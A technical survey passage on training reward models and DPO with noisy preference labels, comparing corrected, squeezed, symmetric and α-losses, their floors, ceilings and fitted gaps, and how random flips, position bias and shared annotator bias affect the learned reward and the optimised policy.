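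A popular approximation to the forward-corrected loss is (1 − ε)·log(1 + e^(−z)) + ε·log(1 + e^z). This is label smoothing, known in DPO as conservative DPO, and it treats each label as only 80% certain when ε = 0.2. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it is never smaller than the forward-corrected log loss. It is convex and has a minimum of 0.50 at ε = 0.2, but it is not T-proper, because it effectively applies the flips a second time to labels that already contain them. At ε = 0.2, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.74 in the data and 0.644 after smoothing, which gives a fitted gap z of 0.59. Uncorrected training on the same labels would give 1.05.

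### The ceiling of the clean loss sets the floor of the corrected one

Backward correction does not preserve lower bounds because R has negative entries. T mixes the true labels, and undoing the mixing requires subtraction. If T is square, its inverse has negative entries unless T only permutes the labels. The corrected loss (4/3)ℓ₊ − (1/3)ℓ₋ is therefore unbounded below if ℓ₋ is unbounded above.

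If the clean loss lies between 0 and M, the corrected loss cannot fall below −εM/(1 − 2ε). For example, the Brier loss is at most 1, and its corrected version at ε = 0.2, (4/3)(1 − q)² − (1/3)q², falls from 4/3 at q = 0 to −1/3 at q = 1. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) note that corrected losses can be negative in general. Under known random noise, an upper bound on the clean loss therefore gives the corrected loss a lower bound, in addition to limiting the influence of a single label.

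Yoshida and colleagues work out the general condition with the dual representation, which writes a proper loss on clean labels as −v_k + F(v). Their Theorem 7 says that a loss is T-proper exactly when we can write it as

loss on observed label y = −(Rᵀv)_y + F(v) + Δ_y,

with the same conditions on F as for clean labels. Here Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged. The term Δ averages to zero whatever the true probabilities are, and it vanishes when there are as many observed labels as true ones.

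For a preference pair, the entries of v are z/2 and −z/2, and multiplying by Rᵀ scales both by 1/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, this changes the linear part of the loss from −z/2 to −5z/6. The F of the log loss grows only like z/2 for large z, so the corrected loss is about −z/3, as in the rDPO formula.

The correction changes only the linear part of the loss, so the loss stays convex in v. In 2014 Cid-Sueiro and colleagues stated, without proof, that convexity requires an R without negative entries. In 2018 van Rooyen and Williamson proved that a loss of this form can be convex even if R has negative entries, as long as the developer picks a suitable R. The forward-corrected log loss also fits the theorem, although it is not convex in the reward gap. Its scores v are proportional to the log-odds of the observed label, and it is an ordinary logistic loss in those log-odds.

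By Theorem 13, the loss −(Rᵀv)_y + F(v) is T-proper and bounded below if F(v) minus the largest entry of Rᵀv is bounded below. For preferences at ε = 0.2, this condition requires F to grow at least as fast as 5|z|/6, compared with |z|/2 for clean labels. The condition is not necessary in general, but the exception Yoshida and colleagues mention involves the term Δ, which is absent when there are two true and two observed labels.

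Proposition 14 restates the condition in terms of probabilities. Each column of R corresponds to one observed label. The column for an observed positive label is (4/3, −1/3), so given that single observation, the inverse noise model assigns "probabilities" of 133% to the true label being positive and −33% to it being negative. The floor exists if and only if the convex conjugate of F is finite at every column of R. On genuine probabilities, the conjugate equals the function S of the Savage representation. For the log loss, the conjugate is infinite anywhere outside the range from 0 to 1, so there is no floor. For the Brier loss, it equals 1/3 at (4/3, −1/3), so the floor is −1/3.

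### Restoring the floor by squeezing the scores

Any F that grows faster than in proportion to v meets the condition of Theorem 13. Yoshida and colleagues therefore propose adding a penalty on large scores,

(k/2) Σ |v_j|^α, with k > 0 and α > 1,

which they call generalised logit squeezing. The penalty is convex and does not depend on the label, so it becomes part of F, and the loss remains T-proper for every such k and α. With α = 2, the penalty for a preference pair is kz²/4. At k = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the loss on a single label becomes log(1 + e^(−z)) − z/3 + 0.025z². It reaches its lowest value, −1.11, at a gap of 6.7, and rises again beyond that. There is still no ceiling.

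"T-proper" here refers to the probabilities, and the penalty changes the link between probabilities and scores. For k = 0.1 and α = 2, setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

p = σ(z) + 0.05z.

Even with clean labels, a preference of 0.9 now yields a gap of 1.54 instead of the log-odds, 2.20. The usual logistic function would convert 1.54 to a probability of 0.82. The new formula converts it back to 0.9, which has log-odds of 2.20.

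In classification the changed link does little harm, since the class with the highest score stays the same. But policy training uses a reward model's raw scores directly. At β = 1, a gap of 1.54 multiplies the odds of the better response by 4.7, compared with 9 for the correct gap. Converting the scores back afterwards is not straightforward, because squeezed gaps are not additive. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.9 each under the Bradley–Terry model, the best squeezed gap between A and C is 2.05, not twice 1.54. The best gap never exceeds 2.13, however strong the preference, so the squeezing that gives the loss a floor also limits the range of the reward.

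A smaller k distorts the gaps less but lowers the floor. With α = 2, the floor is near −(ε/(1 − 2ε))²/k, so at ε = 0.2, setting k = 0.01 moves it to −11. Lowering α to 1 works only if k is large enough, which means at least 2/3 at the same ε. The penalty then has a sharp corner at zero, and the best gap is zero for every preference between 0.17 and 0.83. The loss is still T-proper, but not strictly, because all those preferences have the same best gap.

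An older remedy changes the training procedure. R divides each example's loss into a part for a true positive label and a part for a true negative one. Averaged over a batch, each part estimates a clean loss, which cannot be negative. When an estimate is negative, the method updates the model's weights to increase the loss. Yoshida and colleagues trace this technique to 2017 work by Kiryo and colleagues and classify the result as bounded below but improper.

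A simplified version, which replaces negative estimates with zero, shows how properness fails. For a batch of one pair with a positive label at ε = 0.2, the loss is (4/3)ℓ₊ − (1/3)ℓ₋. The second term is negative, and replacing it with zero leaves (4/3)ℓ₊. This is the uncorrected loss times a constant, so the best prediction goes from 0.9 back to 0.74. In large batches the estimates are rarely negative, so most of the correction remains.

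With ε = 0.2 and a true preference of 0.9, the losses compare as follows:

| Loss | Floor on one label | Ceiling | T-proper | Convex in the gap | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, uncorrected | 0 | None | No | Yes | 1.05 |
| Conservative | 0.50 | None | No | Yes | 0.59 |
| Backward logistic (rDPO) | None | None | Yes | Yes | 2.20 |
| The same with squeezing, k = 0.1, α = 2 | −1.11 | None | Yes | Yes | 1.54 |
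| Backward Brier, logistic link | −0.33 | 1.33 | Yes | No | 2.20 |
| Forward log loss | 0.22 | 1.61 | Yes | No | 2.20 |

### The lowest average loss that noise allows

A floor on the loss for each label does not by itself prevent a model from fitting flipped labels. Toner and Storkey show why by considering the average loss. Random flips are unpredictable, so a model that has not seen the labels cannot, on average, achieve a lower loss than the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities of the observed labels. For the log loss, this minimum is the entropy of the observed labels. If the true labels are certain and ε = 0.2, it is −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.50 nats.

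The forward-corrected log loss can fall to 0.22 on every label, so a training average between 0.22 and 0.50 on a large dataset is a sign that the model has memorised some of the flips. In Toner and Storkey's example, with 40% noise, the two figures are 0.51 and 0.67. They propose training on the absolute difference between a batch's average loss and a chosen bound B. When the average drops below B, the gradient changes sign and training undoes part of the fit.

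They set B to the entropy for equal flips at the estimated average rate, which is 0.50 for a rate of 20%. This assumes that the true labels are nearly certain, but preference labels often are not. With a true preference of 0.9 the entropy of the observed labels is 0.57, and with 0.6 it is 0.69, so a bound of 0.50 would still let the model fit noise. Uneven noise can make the bound too high. If half the pairs had no flips and the other half had 40%, the average rate would still be 20%, but with certain true labels the lowest attainable average loss would be 0.34. A bound of 0.50 would then stop training while there was still something to learn.

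Toner and Storkey leave backward correction to future work, but the same reasoning applies to it and gives a different lower bound. The expected backward-corrected loss equals the expected clean loss, so its lowest attainable average is zero when the true labels are certain and 0.33 when every true preference probability is 0.9. A clearly negative average rDPO training loss on a large dataset can therefore only come from fitting the flipped labels.

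### A wrong flip rate

Suppose the developer assumes a flip rate of ε′ when the true rate is ε. With unlimited data, both corrections lead to the same prediction, (s − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′), where s is the observed share of labels for the first response. For a true preference of 0.9 and a true flip rate of 0.2, s is 0.74:

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted probability | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
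| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 0.30 | 1 | Grows without limit |

Underestimating the noise rate corrects the loss only partly, but this is still better than no correction. Overestimating it exaggerates the preferences, and the error soon becomes severe. At an assumed rate of 0.25, the policy's odds in favour of the better response rise by a factor of 49 at β = 1, instead of the correct 9. At 0.30, no prediction can produce a share as high as 0.74. The backward-corrected logistic loss is then unbounded below, even in expectation. The expected forward-corrected loss levels off at 0.58, but the gap that minimises it is also infinite. Strong preferences are the most sensitive to overestimation. When the true preference is 0.99, any assumed rate above 0.206 makes the gap infinite.

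If the clean loss is bounded, using the wrong R changes the corrected loss by a limited amount, though the bound does not limit the effect on the gap. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) show that the change in the loss is at most the size of the error in R times the largest value of the clean loss. For example, assuming a noise rate of 0.25 when the true rate is 0.2 changes the corrected Brier loss by at most 0.33 on any label. The logistic loss has no such limit because it is unbounded.

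Some ways of estimating the noise rate can overestimate it, which is the more dangerous error. Patrini and colleagues show how to estimate T from the noisy labels if, for each class, the data include a "perfect example" whose true label is certain. If ε is 0.2, a pair with a true preference of 1 would have an observed share of 0.8, which gives the correct estimate. But if the strongest preference in the data is 0.95, the highest observed share is 0.77 and the estimate is 0.23. The correction then turns a preference of 0.9 into 0.94 and a preference of 0.95 into certainty. When T is hard to invert, they suggest mixing it with the identity matrix first, which amounts to assuming less noise and so errs on the safer side.

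Chowdhury and colleagues assume ε is known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. Van Rooyen and Williamson describe another option, training with several candidate values and choosing among the resulting predictors on a small set of clean labels. They also look for losses that would need no estimate of T, because assuming the wrong T would not change which of two predictors scores better.

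## Losses that tolerate noise of unknown rate: theorems on symmetric losses

Forward and backward correction both need the flip rate, and overestimating it can make the fitted gaps infinite. Symmetric losses work without knowing the rate, as long as all labels flip with the same probability and that probability is below one half. Under this condition, flips do not change which reward function has the lowest expected loss. However, symmetric losses recover only which response people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it.

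### Why flips cancel

A loss on the reward gap is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K for every z, where K is a constant. (Reid and Williamson use the word for a different property, ℓ₊(q) = ℓ₋(1 − q), which the logistic loss also has.)

Let z be the gap in favour of the response that the true label favours. A flip changes the loss from ℓ(z) to ℓ(−z), which equals K − ℓ(z). The expected loss after flips is therefore

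(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε[K − ℓ(z)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

Averaging over all pairs gives the same relation for the whole dataset. With K = 1 and ε = 0.2, the noisy loss is 0.6 times the clean loss plus 0.2, so two reward functions with clean losses of 0.10 and 0.30 have noisy losses of 0.26 and 0.38. Ranking any two reward functions by noisy loss gives the same order as ranking them by clean loss, so the result holds however limited the reward model is.

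van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, credit Manwani and Sastry with showing in 2013 that this condition is sufficient. They point out that backward correction only rescales a symmetric loss and adds a constant, so a developer can skip the correction. They also prove a converse. If a loss and its backward-corrected version rank all predictors in the same order at every flip rate, including predictors that give random scores, the loss must be symmetric. They leave open whether symmetry is also necessary when only the accuracy of the best classifier has to survive the flips.

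The identity concerns expected losses. Label flips multiply the differences between these losses by 1 − 2ε, so noisier labels still require more data, as with backward correction.

The guarantee also assumes that every pair has the same flip rate. If pair i has its own rate εᵢ, its loss is weighted by 1 − 2εᵢ, which can change the ranking of reward functions. Olmin and Lindsten (2022) report in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* that earlier work by Ghosh and colleagues extends the guarantee to such noise if the loss is never negative and the best model's clean loss is zero. Every rate must still be below one half. When a shared bias makes most annotators choose the worse response, the weight is negative, and a symmetric loss favours the wrong order just as the logistic loss does.

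### The sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses

Nishimori and colleagues consider three symmetric losses for reward models and use them in a training method called symmetric preference optimisation (SymPO).

| Loss | Formula | K | At z = −10 | At z = 0 | At z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Ramp | (1 − z)/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 2 | 11 | 1 | −9 |

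The sigmoid loss is 1 − σ(z). With the logistic link, this is the absolute error of the predicted probability, which was given earlier as an example of an improper loss. The ramp loss is linear for gaps between −1 and 1 and constant on either side. The unhinged loss is named after the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which has the same slope until it reaches zero and then stays there.

The unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss, up to scaling and added constants. A symmetric loss satisfies ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z). If ℓ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so ℓ is both convex and concave and must be a straight line. A line with nonzero slope is unbounded below, so a nonconstant symmetric loss cannot be both convex and bounded below.

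### Who wins, but not by how much

If the true probability of preferring the first response is p and z is now the gap in its favour, the expected symmetric loss is

pℓ(z) + (1 − p)ℓ(−z) = (2p − 1)ℓ(z) + (1 − p)K.

For every p above one half, the expected loss is lowest where ℓ(z) is lowest. A 51% preference and a 99% preference therefore have the same best gap. For the ramp loss, any gap of at least 1 is equally good. The expected sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so its best gap is infinite. The same is true of the unhinged loss, and if the developer restricts the gap to between −B and B, the best gap is at one of the two ends.

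Infinite gaps would make the trained policy choose the preferred response every time at any finite β, even for a 51% preference. Real training stops before the gaps become infinite because the slope of the sigmoid loss shrinks in magnitude, from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.0066 at a gap of 5. The final gaps therefore depend on the annotators' preferences, the learning rate, the length of training and any penalty on large scores.

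Some information about preference strength can remain this way. If the gaps of two pairs could move independently, gradient descent on the expected sigmoid loss would initially widen the gap for a 90% preference 40 times as fast as the gap for a 51% preference. After long training, the first gap would be larger by about log 40 = 3.7, whereas the true difference in log-odds is 2.2, and both gaps would still be growing. Flipping labels at the same rate for both pairs slows the growth of both gaps by the same factor.

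Olmin and Lindsten prove that a loss cannot be strictly proper if label noise leaves its best predictions unchanged. They also consider a weaker requirement, calibration, which means, for example, that when the model predicts 80%, the labels agree with it 80% of the time. Symmetric losses do not guarantee calibration either.

Symmetry also does not prevent memorisation. Suppose the true labels are certain, ε = 0.2 and each pair has one label. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly with very large gaps has an average sigmoid loss of 0.2 on the noisy labels, while one that memorises every noisy label has a loss near zero. Olmin and Lindsten observed such overfitting in experiments. The sigmoid loss's small slope at large gaps can delay this overfitting, as can that of the Brier loss with a logistic link.

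### Convex proper losses change their answer under flips

Reid and Williamson prove an opposing result for proper losses. They call a loss robust at a preference p if the clean and flipped labels share at least one best prediction.

The proof treats a proper loss as a weighted mixture of threshold losses, each of which penalises a prediction only for being on the wrong side of a probability c. Label flips change the best prediction for a threshold loss only if they move the preference probability across c. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, a preference of 0.9 becomes 0.74, crossing every threshold between the two values. A strictly proper loss puts some weight on every interval of thresholds, so flips change its best prediction for every preference except 0.5. Convex proper losses are strictly proper, so none of them is robust in this sense.

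A nonconvex loss is not necessarily robust to label noise. The Brier loss with a logistic link is nonconvex, and its best prediction also moves to 0.74. The zero-one loss is robust because its best prediction depends only on whether the label probability is above or below one half, and flipping both labels at the same rate, if that rate is below one half, does not change this.

This result is about probabilities, but a prediction of 0.74 still picks out the right winner. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that, if the model can represent any function, a loss whose best prediction favors the likelier label still favors it when both labels are flipped at the same rate. Olmin and Lindsten extend this to strictly proper losses with flip rates that vary between inputs but stay below one half. With unlimited data and such a model, minimizing the logistic loss therefore also identifies the right winners,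 so symmetric losses have no advantage in accuracy.

### How random flips defeat a convex loss

Flips can do much more damage to less flexible models. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, study boosting, which adds up the weighted votes of many simple classifiers and chooses the weights to reduce a convex loss. Their theorem covers every convex, differentiable, non-increasing loss that slopes downward at z = 0 and approaches zero for large z, including the logistic and exponential losses. For any such loss and any flip rate between 0 and one half, there is a dataset that a weighted sum can classify perfectly without noise, but minimising the loss with noise produces a weighted sum that gets half the examples wrong.

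The dataset has only four examples with two features, and it carries over directly to preferences. Each example becomes a pair of responses, described by how much the better response exceeds the other on each feature. Call the features accuracy and length:

| Pair | Accuracy difference | Length difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Large margin" | 1 | 0 |
| "Puller" | γ | 5γ |
| "Penalizers" (two identical pairs) | γ | −γ |

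Here γ is a small positive number. The reward is a weighted sum of the two features. A reward with all its weight on accuracy ranks every pair correctly.

With flips, a large weight on accuracy produces a high loss whenever the large-margin pair has the wrong label, because the convex loss is large for confident mistakes. The weight on accuracy therefore stays modest, and the small accuracy differences in the other pairs add little to their reward gaps. The puller then raises the weight on length. For the logistic loss with ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, the best weights are about 1.64 on accuracy and 2.60 on length. The better response in each penalizer pair gets a gap of 0.05 × (1.64 − 2.60) ≈ −0.05, so the reward model ranks both pairs wrongly.

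The annotators in this example do not favour length, and their errors are purely random. The bias towards length comes from fitting a restricted model to noisy labels.

Neither early stopping nor a preset limit on the sum of the absolute weights prevents the failure. In a larger test with 21 binary features and 10% of labels flipped, Long and Servedio ran three convex boosting algorithms on 100 datasets. The algorithms' average training errors were between 27% and 33%, although an equal vote of the features classifies every example correctly under the original labels. The theorem is still a worst-case result, because γ depends on the loss and the flip rate.

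### A convex loss that survives, and its cost

The theorem does not apply to the unhinged loss because that loss is unbounded below. Large negative losses on correctly labelled pairs offset the large positive losses on flipped ones. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with a limit on the length of the weight vector, the weights that minimize the loss are proportional to the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses. Flipping every label with the same probability ε multiplies this average by 1 − 2ε and leaves its direction unchanged.

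In the four-pair example with γ = 0.05, the averages are 0.29 for accuracy and 0.04 for length, and they rank every pair correctly. Van Rooyen and colleagues trained classifiers on 800 noisy examples drawn from a version of this dataset. With 40% of the labels flipped, classifiers trained with the unhinged loss made no errors on clean test data in 125 trials, while those trained with the hinge loss had an average error rate of 42%.

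They also show that a strong enough penalty on the squared weights gives other convex losses almost the same protection. The penalty keeps all gaps near zero, where a smooth loss is almost a straight line, so the direction of the best weights approaches that of the unhinged solution. The drawback is that the gaps are very small.

The squared loss (1 − z)² is another exception, which they credit to Manwani and Sastry. It is convex and bounded below, but it rises again for gaps above 1, so Long and Servedio's theorem does not cover it. Its expected value is 1 − 2(2p − 1)z + z², and flips multiply 2p − 1 by 1 − 2ε. If the reward is a weighted sum, the best weights all shrink by that factor, so every pair keeps its order. A loss can therefore tolerate noise without being symmetric. But the squared loss has the drawback described earlier, that its best gaps are not additive under the Bradley–Terry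 model.

Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, reply that robustness to noise is of little use if the classifier is already bad without noise. In their example, a quarter of the data points have features (1, 0), a quarter have roughly (0.05, 1), and half have (0.05, −0.1), with all labels positive and no flips. Putting all the weight on the first feature again classifies every point correctly. The unhinged loss instead gives weights proportional to the feature averages, 0.29 and 0.20, so the third group gets a slightly negative score and half the points are misclassified. The robustness theorem guarantees only that label flips do not make this result worse.

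The unhinged loss falls as much when a correct gap widens as when a wrong one shrinks by the same amount, so a few pairs with large feature differences can dominate the average. It also treats each feature separately, so if better answers tend to be longer, length gets a positive weight even when annotators care only about quality. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss has reached reasonable accuracy on natural data.

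The ramp loss avoids this failure because it stops decreasing once a gap reaches 1. In the 2021 example, a weight of 20 on the first feature makes every gap at least 1, so the ramp loss on clean labels is exactly zero. By the symmetric identity, the same weights are optimal under equal flips. However, the ramp loss is not convex, so training is not generally guaranteed to find the best weights.

### Is the loss or the model to blame?

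Proper losses are supposed to lead to the best possible probabilities, yet in Long and Servedio's example they lead to a classifier no better than a coin flip. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) start from this apparent paradox in *What killed the Convex Booster?* and prove that the failure extends to proper losses that treat positive and negative labels differently, and that these losses can do even worse than a coin flip.

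Their explanation is that a weighted sum of two features cannot represent the right answer. When ε = 0.2 and the true labels are certain, every example should get a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. No pair of weights gives all four examples the same gap. A decision tree can give each example its own score. Mansour and colleagues prove that, with decision trees and the same convex losses, their boosting algorithm learns the best predictor at any flip rate below one half. They assume that the training data cover every possible input, so the result does not address overfitting.

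Neural reward models are much more flexible than weighted sums of two features, so the original example is less worrying for them. But the gap must still be a difference between two scores, and this restriction alone can reverse the order of two responses. In the earlier example, annotators prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each. If we add a response D that they prefer to C with probability 0.99, then D is the best response, because its true score is 4.60 above C's while A's is 4.39 above.

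After flips at ε = 0.2, the fitted gaps for these three pairs put A 2.09 above C and D 1.35 above C, so the logistic loss ranks A over D. Direct comparisons between A and D would push the fit toward the correct order, but if they and the other missing pairs are rare enough, the reversal remains even with unlimited data and a separate score for every response.

The expected sigmoid loss avoids this problem. Scaling up any correctly ordered rewards pushes the loss on every pair toward its minimum, so the correct order is optimal as long as annotators sometimes compare each pair. This is a reason to consider symmetric losses even for very flexible reward models, though in practice rare comparisons contribute little to training.

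### Between the log loss and the sigmoid loss

Sypherd, Nock and Sankar (2021), in *Being Properly Improper*, look for losses that can undo a distortion of the labels through an adjustable parameter. Their main example is the α-loss, which for a positive label is

(α/(α − 1)) · (1 − q^((α − 1)/α)).

The α-loss becomes the log loss as α approaches 1 and 1 − q as α goes to infinity. With the logistic link, 1 − q is the sigmoid loss. For any α above 1, the loss lies between 0 and α/(α − 1), so for α = 2 it lies between 0 and 2.

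If a share s of the observed labels favours the first response, the best gap is α·log(s/(1 − s)), which is α times the gap under the log loss. This gap is finite for every finite α and s strictly between 0 and 1. The sigmoid loss pushes gaps to infinity because it is the limiting case as α → ∞.

Random flips shrink gaps, and an α above 1 stretches them again. At ε = 0.2 the results are:

| True preference | True gap | Gap with log loss | Gap with α = 2 | α that recovers the true gap |
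|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1.68 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 1.77 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 2.09 | 2.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 2.70 | 3.41 |

No single α corrects every pair, and finding the right one for each would require knowing the true preference. Sypherd and colleagues prove that some fixed α above 1 still gives probabilities closer to the true ones, on average, than the log loss does. The theorem applies to any noise that moves every preference towards one half without crossing it, including equal flips. It does not give a value for α, and on clean labels α = 2 would double every gap.

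The gain may be smaller than it looks for reward learning. When the reward model can fit every pair's best gap, α = 2 gives the same optimal policy as the log loss with β halved. The choice of α has an effect beyond rescaling β only when the model cannot fit all the gaps or training has not reached the minimum.

### Seven losses compared

The corrected losses in this table are derived from the log loss, and the Brier loss uses the logistic link. The numbers are for ε = 0.2, and the last column assumes a true preference of 0.9.

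| Loss | Strictly proper | Floor | Ceiling | Convex in the gap | Needs ε | Best gap (true gap 2.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | For the observed labels | 0 | None | Yes | No | 1.05 |
| Forward-corrected | For the true labels | 0.22 | 1.61 | No | Yes | 2.20 |
| Backward-corrected | For the true labels | None | None | Yes | Yes | 2.20 |
| Brier | For the observed labels | 0 | 1 | No | No | 1.05 |
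| Sigmoid | No | 0 | 1 | No | No | Infinite |
| Ramp | No | 0 | 1 | No | No | Any gap of at least 1 |
| Unhinged | No | None | None | Yes | No | Infinite |

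## From learned reward to optimised policy: theory under random and systematic errors

Policy training depends on how strongly people prefer one response to another, and symmetric losses do not recover that strength. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking still guarantees some improvement in the policy. Random label flips usually leave the ranking intact, but an error shared by all annotators can reverse it, and in that case changing the loss does not help.

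### A correct ranking improves the policy

A learned reward is rank-preserving if it puts two responses in the right order whenever their true rewards differ. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for any such reward, under the usual KL penalty, has a higher average true reward than the reference policy. They assume that the reference policy can produce every response and that at least two responses differ in true reward.

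The shortest proof, which they give for DPO but which also works for a separate reward model, uses the factor w by which training multiplies a response's probability. This factor is e^(r/β) divided by a constant, and its average under the reference is 1. It follows that

average true reward after training − average true reward before = Cov(r_true, w),

where the covariance is over responses drawn from the reference. A response with a higher true reward has a higher learned reward, and so a larger w. Two quantities that rise together have a positive covariance, so the policy improves.

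Optimising a learned reward can raise the average true reward even when the sizes of the learned gaps are badly wrong. Suppose three equally likely responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 but learned rewards of 0, 0.1 and 5. At β = 1, the average true reward still rises from 1 to 1.98.

Learning a rank-preserving reward from labels takes further assumptions. Most annotators must prefer the better response in every pair, every possible pair must have some chance of being sampled, and the data must be unlimited. The loss must also be classification-calibrated, meaning that for a single pair, the reward gap that minimises it favours the response with the majority of the labels. Nishimori and colleagues conclude that an exact minimiser of such a loss is then rank-preserving. Flipping labels at an equal rate doesn't change which reward minimises a symmetric loss, so the guarantee still holds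 for symmetric losses under this kind of noise.

Going from single pairs to a full ranking requires one more condition, because the gaps must be differences between scores. In the earlier example with four responses, flips made the logistic loss rank A above D even though D was better. This can happen even when every pair appears, as long as A and D are rarely compared directly, so the logistic loss can meet the listed assumptions and still get the order wrong. The sigmoid and ramp losses avoid this failure.

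Minimising the unhinged loss can give responses of different quality the same reward. The expected loss is a weighted sum of the rewards, so if rewards are limited to a fixed range, minimising it generally puts every response at the top or bottom of that range. With three responses of different quality, at least two then tie.

### How little "better than the reference" guarantees

Suppose two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy produces them equally often, and β = 0.5. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.50. Training on a learned reward with the correct gap of 1 raises this average to 0.88, while training on one with a gap of 0.01 raises it only to 0.505, even though both learned rewards preserve the ranking.

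*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy improves slowly if the reward varies little among the responses it produces, however accurate the reward is. A less accurate reward model can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one, and a reward model that suits one language model can work poorly for another. Random label flips reduce this variation by shrinking the gaps between rewards.

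Very large learned gaps cause another problem, which the theorem doesn't cover because it compares true rewards without the KL penalty. If annotators prefer one of two responses 60% of the time, the true reward gap is 0.41, but the sigmoid loss pushes the learned gap towards infinity and the policy towards always giving the preferred response. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, this gains 0.20 in true reward but adds a KL penalty of 0.35, so the policy scores lower than the reference on the objective that training is supposed to maximise.

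The assumption of full coverage is also unrealistic, since no dataset contains every pair of possible texts. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue that a low average error offers little protection, because a strong optimiser finds the rare cases where the error is large. They study learned simulators and apply the same reasoning to learned rewards.

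Overscoring a single rare response can greatly reduce the trained policy's average true reward. Suppose that, before training, a policy is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 responses. Of these, 999 have a true reward of 1 and are scored correctly. The last has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 10. At β = 1, the trained policy produces that response 89% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.999 to 0.11.

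For random flips, there is at least a guarantee that holds with limited data and training steps. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses prompts with two possible one-token answers and assumes that the model's internal representations of the prompts cluster around two directions, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the trained model rarely misranks the answers to a new prompt until the flip rate comes close to one half. The required gap between the flip rate and one half shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is the number of comparisons, so it is about eight times smaller with 100,000 comparisons than with 1,000.

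The theorem covers DPO and its variants with squared and hinge losses, all used without correction for noise. A similar result holds if labels are noisier on close pairs, because the better answer still gets most of the labels. The number of comparisons needed rises sharply when the data are less well separated.

### Errors towards a position and errors towards a source

Nishimori and colleagues also claim that, for reward learning, noise with two different flip rates is equivalent to noise with a single rate, because shuffling the recorded pairs mixes the two rates.

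Suppose response A truly beats response B 40% of the time, and annotators err only in favour of the response shown first. When the second response should win, they pick the first with probability 0.4. If annotators always see A first, A gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the labels, which reverses the ranking.

Swapping the recorded pairs afterwards leaves the loss unchanged, so the best reward is still the one that fits 64%. The overall flip rate after swapping is 0.24 for both labels, as the lemma of Nishimori and colleagues implies, but all the errors on this pair still favour A. The guarantee for symmetric losses requires flips to be independent of the content given the true label, which equal average rates do not ensure. A developer who corrected the swapped data for equal flips at 0.24 would estimate that A wins 77% of the time, which is further from the truth than the 64% in the raw labels.

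Randomising the order of A and B before the annotators choose does help. When A comes second, it wins only if it should win and the annotator makes no error, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. Averaged over both positions, A gets 44% of the labels, and B correctly stays ahead. The errors are now equivalent to flipping every label with the same probability, ε = 0.2, so the usual correction recovers the true rate for A, (0.44 − 0.2)/0.6 = 40%.

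If the placement was not random, the developer can still recover the true preference from the two original rates. With A always first, the estimate is (0.64 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 40%. This calculation requires a record of the order in which annotators saw the responses.

Favouritism towards a source is different because it follows the response when the response changes position. If annotators make errors at the same 40% rate, but in favour of whichever response GPT-4 wrote, and GPT-4 wrote A, then A gets 64% of the labels in either position. Both the logistic loss and a symmetric loss rank A first. A developer who knew the error rate could again recover A's true 40% share, but only if they also knew which responses the annotators favoured.

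The theorem of Nishimori and colleagues requires both error rates to be below one half, but in their motivating example the annotator always chooses GPT-4's response, which makes one of the rates 1. The labels then contain no information about which response is better, so no correction can recover it. Nishimori and colleagues leave errors that depend on the content of the responses to future work.

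### Labels cannot separate a shared bias from a preference

Usually nobody knows how large a bias is, and it cannot be estimated from the labels alone. One group of annotators might judge only quality but add an unjustified bonus to long answers, while another group makes no errors and values length by exactly that amount. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both groups choose each response with the same probabilities. Because a loss depends only on the predictions and the labels, every reward model has the same expected loss on both groups' data. No loss on the labels alone can distinguish the groups, whether it is proper, symmetric or bounded, and collecting more labels doesn't help.

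Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each annotator a personal bias towards responses with some attribute, such as length, and fit these biases together with the reward. They prove that if the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the labels determine the differences between the biases but not their average. For example, two annotators with length bonuses of 1 and 3 produce the same labels as two with bonuses of 0 and 2 if the true reward's weight on length is 1 higher in the second case.

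The choice between such explanations strongly affects the policy. Moving an amount c from the annotators' shared bias into the reward changes no predicted label, but it multiplies the policy's odds of producing a response with the attribute, relative to the same response without it, by e^(c/β). For β = 0.5 and c = 2, this factor is about 55.

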